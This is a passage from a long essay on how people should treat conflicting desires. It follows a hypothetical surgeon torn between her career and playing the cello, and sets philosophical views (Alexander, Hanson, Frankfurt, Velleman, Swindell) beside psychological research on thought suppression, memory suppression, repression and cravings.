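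Procrastination raises a similar problem. Some people avoid cures for it because they fear the cures might work. They would disown the habit if asked, yet they protect it much as Timmy protects his ambition. This can be explained without a hidden goal, in the way one reader explained why addicts avoid rehab. Treatment is unpleasant now and its benefits are far off, so someone who follows expected reward will put it off. But if a motive can detect that a self-help book threatens it, that motive is much more capable than a tornado.

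Another reader enjoyed browsing TV Tropes, a website about storytelling clichés. The desire felt alien to him when he had a job interview to prepare for, but acceptable once the interview was over. He suspected that people would endorse many of the desires they now disown if they achieved their main goals more often. If so, a person may disown a desire only because a more important goal is unmet. The result of the button test would then depend on when he took it, and if he pressed the button before the interview, he would lose something he wanted afterward.

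Sotala objected that Alexander had the relation between conscious and unconscious values backwards. People notice their own moral reactions, he argued, and build conscious principles to fit them. Then a philosopher proposes something like the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. People unconsciously recoil from it, then consciously revise their principles. Sotala granted that people sometimes consciously overrule such reactions, but he thought their principles often give way, and that the unconscious reactions are a better guide to a person's ethics.

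This weakens Alexander's best example. He rejects his instinctive preference for the photogenic American because he believes that lives matter equally, but that belief presumably rests on other moral reactions that he did not choose either. He can use some of his reactions to correct the rest, but if he dismissed them all as having no more moral authority than a tornado, he would have no ethics left to correct them with.

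### Who holds the button

In Alexander's story, the part of the person that does the endorsing always decides whether to press the removal button. The dieter considers the offer calmly, as a hypothetical, and the urge doesn't affect the answer. So the button may not reveal which desires are really the person's own, even though it seems to.

Alexander himself supplied the strongest reason to worry about this in a later essay of the same sequence, where he argued that approving of an action is only a weak motive for doing it. Approval can get you to tell your friends you are going to learn Swahili, because talking takes no effort, but it usually cannot get you to study. He then imagined people who could reprogram themselves by pushing a button. Because this would take no effort, their approved thoughts would finally control everything else. On his own account, then, the button would favour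 the desire a person endorses, whether or not that desire has the better claim.

A fairer version of the test would offer the surgeon a button to remove each drive while the other is active. She would be offered the chance to remove her longing for the cello while she is at her desk with the application due on Friday, and her ambition while she is playing a slow movement. She might say yes both times. The test would then show that each drive gets in the other's way, but it would give no reason to remove either.

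Alexander's distinction does hold for the cookie. A dieter who reaches for one does not usually want to give up dieting, and he says he will start again tomorrow. He still thinks he should diet even as he gives in to the urge, so the two sides are not symmetrical. The test works reasonably well for such passing urges. It begs the question for standing drives, because the person might have reached a quite different verdict if he had reflected from the losing drive's standpoint.

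People may also be too eager to disown motives that conflict with the ones they have chosen. The philosopher David Velleman sees a danger in wanting to become wholehearted this way.

### Controlled burns

Alexander never recommended suppressing every unconscious desire as hard as possible. He compared that policy to fighting every wildfire, which leaves more unburnt fuel and makes the fires that do break out much worse. He pointed out that foresters now let some fires burn under control because they understand what makes fires grow, not because they want to be fair to fire. Whether desires build up in the same way is an empirical question, and psychologists' experiments on the rebound of suppressed thoughts have some bearing on it.

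In practice, this advice can closely resemble Hanson's. Both could lead the surgeon to her hour on Sundays, which also follows Nietzsche's strict timetable. Some readers of Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), which expands Wei Dai's model of a conscious slave and an unconscious master, thought real bargains with the unconscious were possible. Michael Vassar described his conscious thinking in a comment as a forum where inner agents negotiate trades that benefit them all. Another reader said bargaining with himself had worked where other methods had failed, although he had sometimes got away with breaking the deal.

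That last admission counts against him. If he could break the deal without consequences, the other side could not enforce it, and he may simply have been making plans and sometimes changing them. Vassar's trades are hard to tell apart from good planning for the same reason. Still, a drive that cannot negotiate may have a claim to something, just as a newborn baby has a claim to be fed even though it cannot bargain with its parents.

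The disagreement starts to matter if the surgeon's wish to play grows so faint that ignoring it would do no harm. On Alexander's reasoning, she could then drop the Sundays, just as a forester has no reason to burn land where nothing would catch fire. Hanson's position is less clear. Alexander asked him whether people had a moral duty to respect their unconscious preferences or would merely enjoy more inner peace if they did, and Hanson did not settle the question in his reply. If inner peace is the only reason, he too could let her drop the Sundays, since so faint a wish no longer disturbs her peace. She would have to keep them only if her wish to play deserves respect in itself, however little trouble it can cause.

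## The view that some conflicts should stay unresolved

Alexander and Hanson disagree about how the surgeon should treat her wish to play, but both think she should settle the conflict somehow. Several philosophers doubt that she needs to. They think a person can knowingly go on wanting two competing things without being confused, weak or ill. Most of them are arguing against Harry Frankfurt, who regarded such conflict as a disease of the will.

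### Frankfurt's demand

People can step back from their desires and approve or disapprove of them. Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that a desire alone therefore gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of deciding whether the desire should count. She can *identify* with it, which means accepting it as hers and giving it some place among her priorities, however low. Or she can *externalise* it, which means giving it no place and trying to suppress it or get rid of it.

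Frankfurt imagines a sudden desire to kill his son, whom he loves. The desire is real, but he doesn't want to kill his son, and he thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has even a weak reason to do so that better reasons outweigh. The desire is "outlawed and disenfranchised", and if it moved him anyway, it would do so without any authority. Frankfurt thus denies some desires any standing in the self, whereas even a defeated desire keeps its standing in Korsgaard's constitutional model.

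Frankfurt calls a person *wholehearted* when she is fully on one side of each of her conflicts. The opposing desire may persist, even strongly, but she no longer supports it. A person is *ambivalent* when she is inclined both ways and has not taken a side. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that such a person neither prefers one alternative nor likes the two equally. Frankfurt advises her to stop trying to have things both ways and to find some coherent order.

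The surgeon could easily be wholehearted in rejecting her urge to humiliate junior colleagues, but her wish to play the cello is harder because she accepts it as her own. Frankfurt would let her keep that wish and rank it below her career. She need not even approve of it, since identifying with a desire means accepting it rather than endorsing it, as Holton (2009) explains in *Identification*, his lecture notes on Frankfurt. But Frankfurt would not accept her having no ranking, and wanting the headship to come first on Monday and the quartet on Thursday.

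Elsewhere, though, he describes a more drastic way of making up one's mind, a "radical separation of the competing desires" in which the person rejects one desire entirely instead of ranking it below the other. David Velleman attacks this part of the account.

### The Rat Man

In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) bases his objection on the case of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who desperately loved his father and also violently hated him. He would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it, and Freud diagnosed a splitting of the personality.

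Freud thought the patient became ill because he repressed his hatred and acknowledged only his love. Because the two feelings never mixed, neither could soften the other, and they went on pulling him in opposite directions. Freud did not blame the ambivalence itself, since most people who love their parents also resent them for something. The case therefore doesn't support Frankfurt as clearly as it first seems to.

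The repression was unusual because the man was aware of nearly everything except what his thoughts meant. He remembered his hostile thoughts and told Freud about them, but he insisted that thoughts of harm coming to his father were only "trains of thought" and not wishes. He directed his anger at himself and at other people, including Freud. When he first described the thought that gave him his nickname, he broke off to assure Freud that such thoughts were entirely foreign to him.

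Velleman points out that the man did something close to what Frankfurt recommends when he separated two competing feelings and declared one of them not his own, and that this made him ill. He should have accepted that he was hostile to his father as well as fond of him, and let each feeling modify the other.

Velleman also argues that wholeheartedness sounds so attractive because people are afraid their hatred might overwhelm their love, so they like to think of the love as their true self and the hatred as an intruder. He compares this with Sartre's waiter, who is a little too brisk and attentive because he is playing at being a waiter and nothing more. The surgeon could play at being only a surgeon in the same way, which would spare her the thought of the loft.

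### Frankfurt's reply

The best defense of Frankfurt is that he never told people to misdescribe themselves, since a person has to know about a desire before deciding against it. A man who says every morning that he badly wants a drink and is not going to have one is wholehearted by Frankfurt's standard, without repressing anything. The Rat Man, by contrast, never admitted that he had a hostile wish, so he could not decide against it.

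Velleman grants that conscious rejection differs from repression, but suspects that it would have been hardly any healthier for the Rat Man, because it would still have kept his hatred apart from his love.

Frankfurt's own account makes this reply harder to defend. In the 2005 lectures, he compares externalising a desire to an immune response, which may occur without the person's awareness, and says that people put up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against the unwelcome desire. Davenport (2015) defends wholeheartedness in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, but even he concedes that Frankfurt is unclear about how it differs from repression, and holds that his earlier work supplies a better version.

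The reply succeeds for the man who wants a drink. But whether conscious rejection would have helped the Rat Man is a psychological question, and Velleman's evidence is Freud's interpretation of one patient and some common sense about anger. Experiments on suppression are better evidence than either.

His remedy also suits the surgeon less well than the Rat Man. Love and hatred of the same father can change each other, because a son who remembers his father's kindness may become less angry. The surgeon's two drives have different objects, and even if she lets them mingle, she still has only one Thursday a week. The warning does apply to her, though. If she begins to say that the cello was really her mother's idea, or that amateur quartets are faintly embarrassing, she may be doing what the Rat Man did.

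### What a divided person loses

Frankfurt thought that a divided person risked losing herself. Velleman quotes his example of Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands. Frankfurt says that both loves define Agamemnon, so if he gives up either one, the person he had been no longer exists and his story cannot continue. Velleman objects that the story does continue, because Agamemnon goes home and his wife murders him. He argues that someone in such a crisis loses only her picture of who she is, and she can form a new one. The surgeon would feel lost for a while if she stopped thinking of herself as a cellist, but she would still exist to feel that way.

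*Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning, 2015) sets out critics' objections that mental conflict impairs a person's ability to act and makes her life go worse.

The first charge is persuasive partly because it compares conflicting values to contradictory beliefs. A traveller who believes that the last train leaves at ten, and also that it leaves at eleven, is wrong about at least one of them. In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, Marino (2011) calls the corresponding condition in what people value "valuational inconsistency". But the comparison is weaker than the word "inconsistency" suggests, because the surgeon's two drives can compete for the same evenings without either resting on a mistake.

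Coates, in *In Praise of Ambivalence*, goes further and argues that acting well often requires ambivalence. The goods a divided person supposedly loses all depend on what he calls normative competence, roughly the ability to recognise reasons and respond to them. Someone with this ability will often see strong reasons on both sides and so feel drawn both ways. If the surgeon turned down the quartet without any regret, Coates might wonder whether she had understood what she was giving up.

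This argument is persuasive about seeing reasons, but a person can see a reason without feeling torn by it. A judge may recognise that the losing side had a good case and feel no conflict about the ruling. To show that the surgeon needs to keep feeling the pull, Coates has to rely on the further idea that only someone who wants the thing in question can fully understand some of the reasons for it. That is plausible for music and friendship, but less plausible for something like planning permission.

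Ambivalence need not make a person incoherent to others either. LSE's *Mental Conflict* discusses Dan, who is hostile to his family's move to Egypt even though he considers it essential. His opposing attitudes make sense together in light of what else he thinks and feels, and what he says or leaves unsaid. Other people can therefore understand him as a single person with mixed feelings.

Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* addresses the second charge with cases in which ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. The surgeon's Sundays with the cello might be one. If she were wholeheartedly committed to being head of department, the hour of playing would just be an hour away from her desk. It delights her because part of her would rather be doing this all week. If *Emotional Self Dissonance* (2026) is right that some tension among the things a person cares about is inevitable,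 she could not get rid of all such feelings anyway.

Ambivalence does little to satisfy the weaker drive. A surgeon who has not played the cello for ten years, and who sighs whenever she hears one, is thoroughly ambivalent, but she has done nothing to satisfy her wish to play. Ambivalence is an attitude towards both drives, and it is compatible with almost any division of time between them.

### A time for each drive

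A more practical version of the view divides time between the conflicting drives. When Sotala wrote about resolving disagreements between subagents, a reader replied that integration is sometimes a bad idea. The reader argued that nobody would want all their rules of thumb to spread to every domain at once, because many would not apply there and having too many options would make their decisions worse.

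A surgeon who also plays in a quartet is better off keeping a different set of habits for each role, even though the two sets conflict. In the operating theatre she decides fast, speaks first and expects everyone to follow, while in the quartet she waits for the others and lets a slow passage take as long as it needs. The violist would leave if she ran rehearsals the way she runs an operation, and waiting for others would be dangerous if a patient were bleeding.

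Sotala answered that he would not count this as a failure of integration. If someone pointed out that he was not applying a programming heuristic to people, he would say that people are not code, and he would feel no contradiction. He would feel a contradiction only if two of his rules applied to the same situation and required opposite actions.

The two hardly disagree about the cases, but Sotala's answer shows that the division works only as long as each situation clearly belongs to one drive. Seven o'clock on a Thursday belongs to both, and so does a phone call from the ward during a rehearsal. She has to draw the boundary somewhere, and if she draws it when only her ambition is active, the result will still be a compromise, but one that leaves her music only the evenings that the department doesn't want.

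A surgeon who plays the cello can keep the two drives in separate places without doing what the Rat Man did with his love and hatred, provided she admits to both wherever she is. She can put the cello out of her mind while she operates and still mention it at lunch. It would be more worrying if nobody at the hospital knew she played.

### Settled or stuck

Frankfurt's critics and defenders often have different people in mind. Swindell argues that Frankfurt himself treated two decisions as one, whether to accept a desire as one's own and which accepted desire to act on now. Someone can have trouble with either. Her example is a man who wants to raise children well and also to devote himself intensely to his career. Like the surgeon, he accepts both of his desires but cannot decide which to act on.

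Swindell then distinguishes two degrees of ambivalence. In *paralysing* ambivalence, the person never decides. She describes a seventy-year-old man who was paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a car crash. He wanted to live, but he also wanted not to live like that. After weeks of talking with his family, his doctors and an ethicist, he still did not know which he wanted more, and no compromise was possible. In *residual* ambivalence, the person decides but still feels the pull of the other desire.

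Suppose the surgeon takes the headship, keeps her Sundays, and for years feels a pang at seven on Thursdays. Her ambivalence is residual, and she can live perfectly well with it. She can act on her decision long enough to run a department. If she has regrets, they are probably the kind Swindell describes as directed at the world, meaning that she is sorry she had to choose but does not think she chose wrongly.

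Suppose instead that she drafts her application on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday. On Wednesday she promises the violist that she is staying, and on Thursday she cancels the rehearsal to start the application again. She is a distracted candidate and a cellist who hasn't practised, so both drives are less satisfied than either would be if she simply decided. If she keeps this up until the closing date, she will lose the headship without ever deciding against it. People seek help when they are in this state, and telling her that mature people are often ambivalent wouldn't help her.

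Therapists probably see far more people like the second surgeon than like the first, who has no reason to seek therapy. They may therefore judge ambivalence too harshly. A philosopher who pictures only the first surgeon could judge it too favorably.

Another of Swindell's examples shows that a person can remain ambivalent while suppressing one of the wishes, so the distinction between the two is not the only one that matters. John is engaged to Chris, with whom he has a young child, and has recently felt called to become a priest. After some turmoil, he commits himself to his family. He still feels drawn to the priesthood when he drives past a church, and Swindell offers him as a case of residual ambivalence. But whenever he feels like looking at a website for priests, he turns his thoughts to something else, and when he misses the Church, he reminds himself of what he would lose. He keeps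 to his decision partly by deliberately suppressing the other wish. The surgeon might likewise switch off the radio when a cello suite comes on, and still sincerely describe herself as a person with two loves.

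## What happens to a suppressed thought, memory or wish

Whenever John feels drawn to the priesthood, he turns his mind to something else, a method psychologists have studied since the 1980s. His wish may fade, or he may end up thinking about the priesthood more than if he had left the matter alone. The surgeon, who switches off the radio when a cello suite comes on, faces the same uncertainty.

Researchers have mainly used two procedures, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people try to keep a thought out of their minds for several minutes, and it may come back more readily afterwards. In the other, people see a reminder of something but stop themselves from recalling it, and later they remember it slightly less well.

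### The white bear

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone for five minutes and say whatever came into their heads while a tape recorder ran. Half had to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they failed, then spend the next five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

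Students who were trying not to think of the bear still thought of it more than once a minute. When students deliberately thought about the bear after first suppressing it, they mentioned it or rang the bell about 22 times in five minutes, compared with about 16 times for students who had started by thinking about it. (Both figures are sums of the published averages.) Their thoughts of the bear also became more frequent as the minutes passed, whereas in every other part of the experiment people gradually lost interest.

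Wegner and colleagues thought the problem came from how people distract themselves. Someone trying not to think about a white bear looks around for another subject, such as the light switch. She soon loses interest in it, remembers that she is supposed to be avoiding the bear, and has to find another distraction. By the end she has used the light switch, the table and her shoes as distractions, so all of them now remind her of the bear.

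To test this, the researchers gave some people in a second experiment a single substitute, a red Volkswagen, to think of whenever the bear came to mind. Having the substitute did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression. Afterwards, though, these people thought of the bear about 21 times, compared with 34 times among people who had suppressed it without a substitute and 15 among people who had not yet suppressed it.

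If this explanation is right, the surgeon would do better to fill her Thursdays with one absorbing activity, such as learning Italian, than with whatever is at hand. Otherwise the crossword, the ironing and the ward rota would all come to remind her of the quartet. Wegner and colleagues also suggested that travel relieves old worries because people leave these accidental reminders at home.

These students became preoccupied with a white bear because they had tried not to think about it, not because they wanted one, so the rebound is a poor guide to anyone's wishes. If the surgeon spends a month trying not to think of the cello and then thinks of it constantly, she may conclude that she longs to play, though the effort alone might have caused the thoughts. *Backfired?* (2022), a review of the field in a Chinese journal, describes four competing explanations, including a related one called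 the *motivational inference* account. On this account, people notice that a thought is hard to keep out and conclude that they must want to express it. Struggling against a weak wish could therefore convince someone that it is strong.

### Why trying can backfire

Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) offers a more general theory, in which a person who tries to control her mind starts two processes. An *operating process*, which takes effort, searches for mental contents that fit the state she wants, here anything other than the cello. A *monitoring process*, which is automatic and needs very little mental capacity, searches for signs of failure, here thoughts of the cello, so that the operating process can restart when needed.

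She needs the monitoring process because she cannot correct a lapse she has not noticed, but it also keeps her sensitive to what she is avoiding. As long as she has attention to spare, the effortful search has the larger effect and she mostly succeeds. When she is tired, hurried or occupied with something else, that search falters while the automatic monitoring continues. She may then be more alert to the cello than if she had never tried to avoid it.

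The theory therefore predicts an increase in the thought during suppression only under *mental load*, such as stress, time pressure or a second task. Psychologists call this increase *immediate enhancement*. *Rebound* is the increase after a person stops suppressing the thought. The theory predicts it whether or not she was under load. Wegner attributed rebound to the reminders that people create while distracting themselves.

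This complicates the use of stress to test whether the surgeon's wish has survived. On Wegner's theory, stress brings back any thought she is trying to keep out, whether or not it reflects a wish. If she were also trying not to think about a patient who died, that thought would return on the same bad nights as the cello, though she has no wish for a patient to die. The return of the cello would mainly show that she had been trying not to think about it. This is some evidence against deletion, since she has less reason to guard against a wish that has gone, but people do go on guarding against temptations that no longer tempt them. Going up to the loft on a bad night would be stronger evidence that the wish had survived.

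### How large the effects are

*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) pooled the controlled experiments and found a small to moderate rebound, meaning that thoughts came back more often after people stopped suppressing them. The size of the rebound depended on the kind of thought and on how the experimenters counted the thoughts. It was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although few studies had included such people. *Emotion Regulation*, a chapter of a university textbook, reports that the analysis covered 28 studies, eight of them with clinical samples, and that thoughts tended to become less frequent during suppression.

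That last result seemed to contradict Wegner's theory. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, argued that it was not a fair test, because earlier reviewers had not separated experiments that put people under mental load from those that did not. They reanalysed 31 studies. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, so that experiments with different measures can be compared. A positive number means that the thought was more frequent or more accessible in people who were suppressing it, or had done so, than in people told to concentrate on it.

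| Period | Mental load | Difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | −1.38 | 35 |
| During suppression | Yes | +0.34 | 7 |
| After suppression | With or without | +0.19 | 41 |

The first figure is very large for psychology, but it makes suppression look more effective than it is. People trying not to think of a bear will of course think of it less than people trying to think of it. A fairer comparison for the surgeon would be with people who think about whatever they like, since her alternative to suppressing thoughts of the cello is to leave them alone, not to concentrate on them. Wang and colleagues excluded experiments that had only this kind of comparison group because they wanted to test Wegner's theory, which concerns deliberate efforts that go wrong.

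For the same reason, the result under load is more impressive than it looks. When people were memorising a string of digits or in pain, a thought was more accessible to those trying to avoid it than to those trying to think of it. But the figure comes from only 355 participants, and most of these studies measured accessibility indirectly, for example by reaction times to related words. The one study that asked people to report their thoughts did not find the effect. So after a night on call, the surgeon might spot the word "cello" in a newspaper unusually fast without having thought about playing.

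The rebound is small, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They warned against treating this as final, because the correction works poorly when results vary as much as these do. They also noted that experimenters have generally measured rebound for only as long as the suppression lasted, so nobody knows whether it continues past about ten minutes.

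The psychologist Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, is even more sceptical. She points out that people accept the ironic increase as a psychological fact, although the results are very inconsistent and owe a good deal to experimental artefacts. She thinks researchers should pay more attention to participants' history with a thought and their reasons for suppressing it. The surgeon, for example, has been playing since she was seven, so she has a history with thoughts of playing that a student doesn't have with thoughts of white bears.

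However, in one of the studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, Trinder and Salkovskis had people suppress their own intrusive thoughts outside the laboratory and reported that long-term suppression made the thoughts more frequent. Suppression may therefore backfire in some cases. But overall, the experiments offer little support for Alexander's comparison of suppressed desires with unburnt fuel. That comparison requires pressure to build up over years, and the experiments show at most a slight increase over a few minutes.

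These results also bear on Velleman's suspicion that consciously rejecting his hatred would hardly have helped the Rat Man. A strong rebound would support that suspicion, because each rejection would bring the hatred back with more force. The textbook chapter reports one study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the modern diagnosis closest to the Rat Man's condition, had a larger rebound than other people. But the pooled results show no such difference for patients in general, so Velleman's suspicion needs other support.

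### Stopping a memory at its cue

Anderson and Green introduced the other procedure, called *think/no-think*, in 2001. According to HED's *Think No-Think*, an entry in a catalogue of psychological tasks, they designed it as a counterpart to tasks in which people have to stop a movement, reasoning that people might be able to stop a recollection too.

Participants first learn pairs of words, such as BEACH and AFRICA, until the first reliably brings the second to mind. They then see the first words of some pairs repeatedly. In a typical version, a green word means that they should say its partner aloud, and a red word means that they should keep its partner out of mind for the few seconds the word stays on the screen. The other pairs do not appear in this phase. Finally, participants see the first word of every pair and try to recall its partner. If they recall fewer of the partners they suppressed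 than of those from the pairs left out of the second phase, suppression has made them forget.

This could mean that BEACH no longer leads to AFRICA as easily, or that the memory of AFRICA has itself become harder to reach. To find out, some researchers use an *independent probe*, a clue that was not part of the original learning, such as "a continent beginning with A". *Suppression‐Induced Forgetting as a Model for Repression* (2024) explains that worse performance with such a probe suggests that people have inhibited the memory itself and not just its link to the original clue.

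The think/no-think task differs from Wegner's in several important ways. Wegner's students had to keep the thought of a bear out of their minds for five minutes, with no reminder to signal when it might come, so they had to keep checking for it. In think/no-think, participants know exactly when the memory is likely to come, stop it for a few seconds and move on to the next word. Wegner also counted how often a thought appeared, while Anderson and Green measured whether people could recall a memory when asked. The same person could show both effects. The surgeon might find a tune from the quartet's repertoire running through her head more often, and also be slightly worse at remembering what they played at their last concert.

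A surgeon who lets the cello suite play on the radio and keeps her mind on the road is therefore doing something like a no-think trial in Anderson's experiments. If she switches the radio off, she avoids the reminder, and her memory is more like the pairs that participants left alone, which they remembered better than the ones they tried to suppress. If think/no-think is a fair model of her situation, hiding the cello in the loft will spare her some discomfort but will not speed up the forgetting.

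MRC CBU's *How the brain stops unwanted thoughts* (2025) summarises a review that Anderson wrote with two colleagues at Cambridge and Stanford. It describes how the right prefrontal cortex, which helps people stop an action, also helps them stop a memory through a pathway to the hippocampus, which is essential for recalling events. This mechanism makes it plausible that people can stop a recollection, but it does not show how much they forget as a result.

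### How much people forget

Suppressing a memory reduces later memory of it only slightly, and people still remember most of what they suppress. *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, a 2025 working paper by Clark, Anderson and colleagues, combined 500 effects from 120 studies. Suppression reduced later recall by about 6%, and the result was much the same with independent probes. When people only had to recognise the word, the reduction was 2–4%. The effect was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

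Several recent experiments raise doubts about whether suppressing a memory makes people even slightly more likely to forget it. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, registered their analysis in advance and tested 80 people, each of whom suppressed ten words ten times. The participants later recalled 87% of the suppressed words and 89% of the words they had left alone. The difference was statistically significant by one method, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured neither. The researchers had suspected that suppression might have the subtler effect of slowing recall, but they found no reliable slowing.

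The largest change in the data was for the words that people had practised recalling, which they remembered 96% of the time and produced faster than before. Rehearsing a memory strengthened it far more than suppressing a memory weakened it.

Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, also registered their plans in advance, and they found no forgetting. They ran their experiment online, and defenders of the effect say it depends on careful conditions, including well-rested participants who follow the instructions exactly. They may be right, but an effect that disappears when people are tired or distracted would be of limited use for forgetting things in ordinary life.

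Another objection is that recalling some words may be what makes people forget the others, since the usual procedure has them spend half their time recalling and half suppressing. *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* (2024) reports an experiment in which 39 people did the standard task and 40 did a version with nothing to recall. Only those who did the standard task forgot the suppressed words. The groups were too small for one experiment to settle the matter, and the results from independent probes still need explaining. But if the objection is right, the surgeon's music might fade less because she refuses to think about the cello than because she rehearses surgery every day, as Nietzsche's advice to divert one's energy into other work would suggest.

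Researchers at several sites have been working on a larger test. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes a registered replication with two common instructions, to keep the mind blank or to think of a substitute. The replication was on the programme of a psychology convention in Barcelona in May, under the same title (Van Schie, 2026).

### Suppressing fears and guilt

Word pairs stir little emotion, so some researchers have applied the method to thoughts that trouble people. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days during the pandemic. According to Medical Xpress (2023), each participant first listed scenarios that could plausibly happen to them in the next two years, including 20 negative ones. Some then practised suppressing fearful thoughts, and others neutral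 ones.

Suppression did not paradoxically increase anyone's fears. People remembered the suppressed fears less well and found them less vivid and less frightening. They also reported less anxiety, negative feeling and depression after the training, and the benefit for depression lasted at least three months. People who began with high anxiety or symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the pandemic gained the most and for longest.

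This seriously challenges the advice never to suppress a distressing thought. The comparison with neutral thoughts helps rule out the possibility that any three days of attention from psychologists would have had the same effect. It does less to rule out the effect of expectation, because people who spend three days fighting their fears may well expect to feel better and report that they do. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, experts called for more research and advised therapists to keep judging each case separately.

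A fear can also fade while the wish behind it stays. Someone who dreads losing her job presumably wants to keep it, and she will still want to keep it after she has practised suppressing the scene in the manager's office until it is vague and no longer makes her heart race. Mamat and Anderson measured the fear and did not try to change what people cared about. By analogy, the surgeon might train herself out of the pang she feels at seven on Thursdays. She would be more comfortable, and an observer who took the pang as a sign of the wish would conclude that the wish had gone. But if the violist rang to say the quartet had moved to Saturdays, she might agree at once to play.

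*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a December 2025 review, covers two related lines of work. Benoit and colleagues found that people who suppressed images of events they feared remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them. When Satish and colleagues had people suppress memories of their own immoral behaviour, the memories intruded less often and the bad feelings attached to them weakened.

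That second result can be harmful as well as helpful. Suppose the surgeon once gave in to her urge to humiliate a junior colleague, and has felt ashamed of it since. Her shame is unpleasant, but it may also make her apologise, or hold her tongue next time. If she suppresses the memory until it no longer hurts, she loses a reason to notice that she has fallen short of something she values. She may still say she values kindness as much as ever, but it will have less effect on what she does, and she will feel better. Therapists who treat people for needless guilt will rightly regard the same effect as a success. The reduction in distress does not show whether a person has lost needless guilt or useful shame.

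### Repression

All of these people knew what they were suppressing. They had to, because, as Wegner and colleagues observed, someone who plans to suppress a thought must keep the plan in mind, and the plan contains the thought. Freud avoided this difficulty by supposing that the unconscious does the suppressing on behalf of the conscious mind. In his account, the person cannot reach the repressed material, but it still influences her behaviour or gives her symptoms.

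The psychologist David Holmes reviewed the laboratory research on this kind of repression in 1990 and concluded that there was no good evidence for it. Otgaar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 and noted that many people still believe in repressed memories.

Defenders of repression can fairly say that it is hard to study, because an experimenter can ask people to suppress a thought but can't ask them to do it unknowingly. Some writers, including Erdelyi, Brewin and Andrews, have therefore used a broader concept of repression that also covers forgetting through deliberate avoidance. Under that concept, the think/no-think task could serve as a laboratory model of repression.

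These experiments would be a weak model of repression even if they all replicated. Forgetting 6% of a list of words is very different from losing all memory of a traumatic event. More importantly, Freud held that repressed material keeps its force and comes out elsewhere, whereas Mamat and Anderson's participants found their suppressed fears less frightening and reported fewer symptoms afterwards. If suppression works as Anderson thinks, it is closer to a slow and very partial deletion than to Freud's repression. Broadening the concept of repression to include it removes what made Freud's claim interesting.

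This does limited damage to Velleman's use of the Rat Man, because Holmes, Otgaar and their opponents disagree about whether people lose access to memories. The Rat Man denied only that his hostile thoughts were wishes, which a person can do without forgetting anything. The surgeon could likewise remember every rehearsal she attended and still be wrong about how much she wants to go back.

Research on *repressive coping* comes closer to that possibility. Psychologists use the term for people who report little anxiety while their bodies show high arousal. Like the weak correlation between questionnaires and indirect measures of motives, this pattern is a reason not to take a calm report at face value. It doesn't show that these people have a hidden wish, or even that they are deceiving themselves, since some may know they are tense and prefer not to tell a researcher. Nor does arousal show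 what caused it. If the surgeon's pulse rose whenever someone mentioned the quartet, she might be longing to play, or she might be dreading another conversation with the violist. Mund and Mitte's meta-analysis of repressive coping and physical health can't settle this question either, because even a strong link with illness could not show what a person wants.

### Cravings

Cravings are closer to drives than thoughts of a white bear are, because they push a person towards an object and she can act on them. In 1987, Wegner and colleagues proposed that a cycle of suppression and rebound might explain both why dieting generally leads to overeating, as Polivy and Herman had concluded, and how one small lapse can send an abstinent person into a full relapse, as Marlatt and Parks had described. In this cycle, a smoker who is trying to quit suppresses thoughts of cigarettes. When something triggers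 a rebound, she is alarmed by how much she is thinking about smoking and suppresses the thoughts harder, which sets up the next rebound.

It is hard to tell from dieting whether suppressing thoughts of food causes overeating, because dieters are also hungry. A person who has eaten too little for three weeks would probably overeat even if she had thought about food all day. To show that suppression matters, researchers have to vary what people do with their thoughts and then measure how much they eat or smoke.

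James Erskine and his colleagues have studied that question, and their titles make their conclusions fairly clear. *Resistance can be futile* (2008) is about what Erskine called behavioural rebound, and *I suppress, therefore I smoke* (2010), written with Georgiou and Kvavilashvili, is about smoking. Wegner's *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing for Any Occasion* (2009) extended his theory to the attraction of forbidden desires. Litvin and colleagues (2012) compared suppression with acceptance as responses to a craving for tobacco. If people do smoke more after suppressing thoughts of smoking, the craving has survived the suppression and might even have grown, though they could also smoke more simply because cigarettes are on their minds.

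Nicotine withdrawal sustains a smoker's craving whatever she thinks about, and most wishes have no such support. The surgeon's wish to play the cello lies somewhere between a craving and the thought of a white bear. She will not fall ill without the cello, but suppressing thoughts of it leaves in place her pleasure in playing, her skill and her friendship with the violist. These could revive the wish in an afternoon, just as a conditioned fear can return after it seems to have gone.

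Hardly any of the experiments deal with a wish like hers. One exception among those that Wang and colleagues pooled is Wegner and Gold's 1995 study, in which people suppressed thoughts of a past relationship. A lost love is much more like the cello than a bear is. In most of the others, people suppress something they have no wish for, at a stranger's request, for a few minutes. Wegner speculated that the effortful search for distractions becomes more automatic with practice. If so, a surgeon who has avoided the subject for ten years may do it with so little effort that she no longer notices, and mental load would not reveal her suppression as it reveals a student's on the first attempt.

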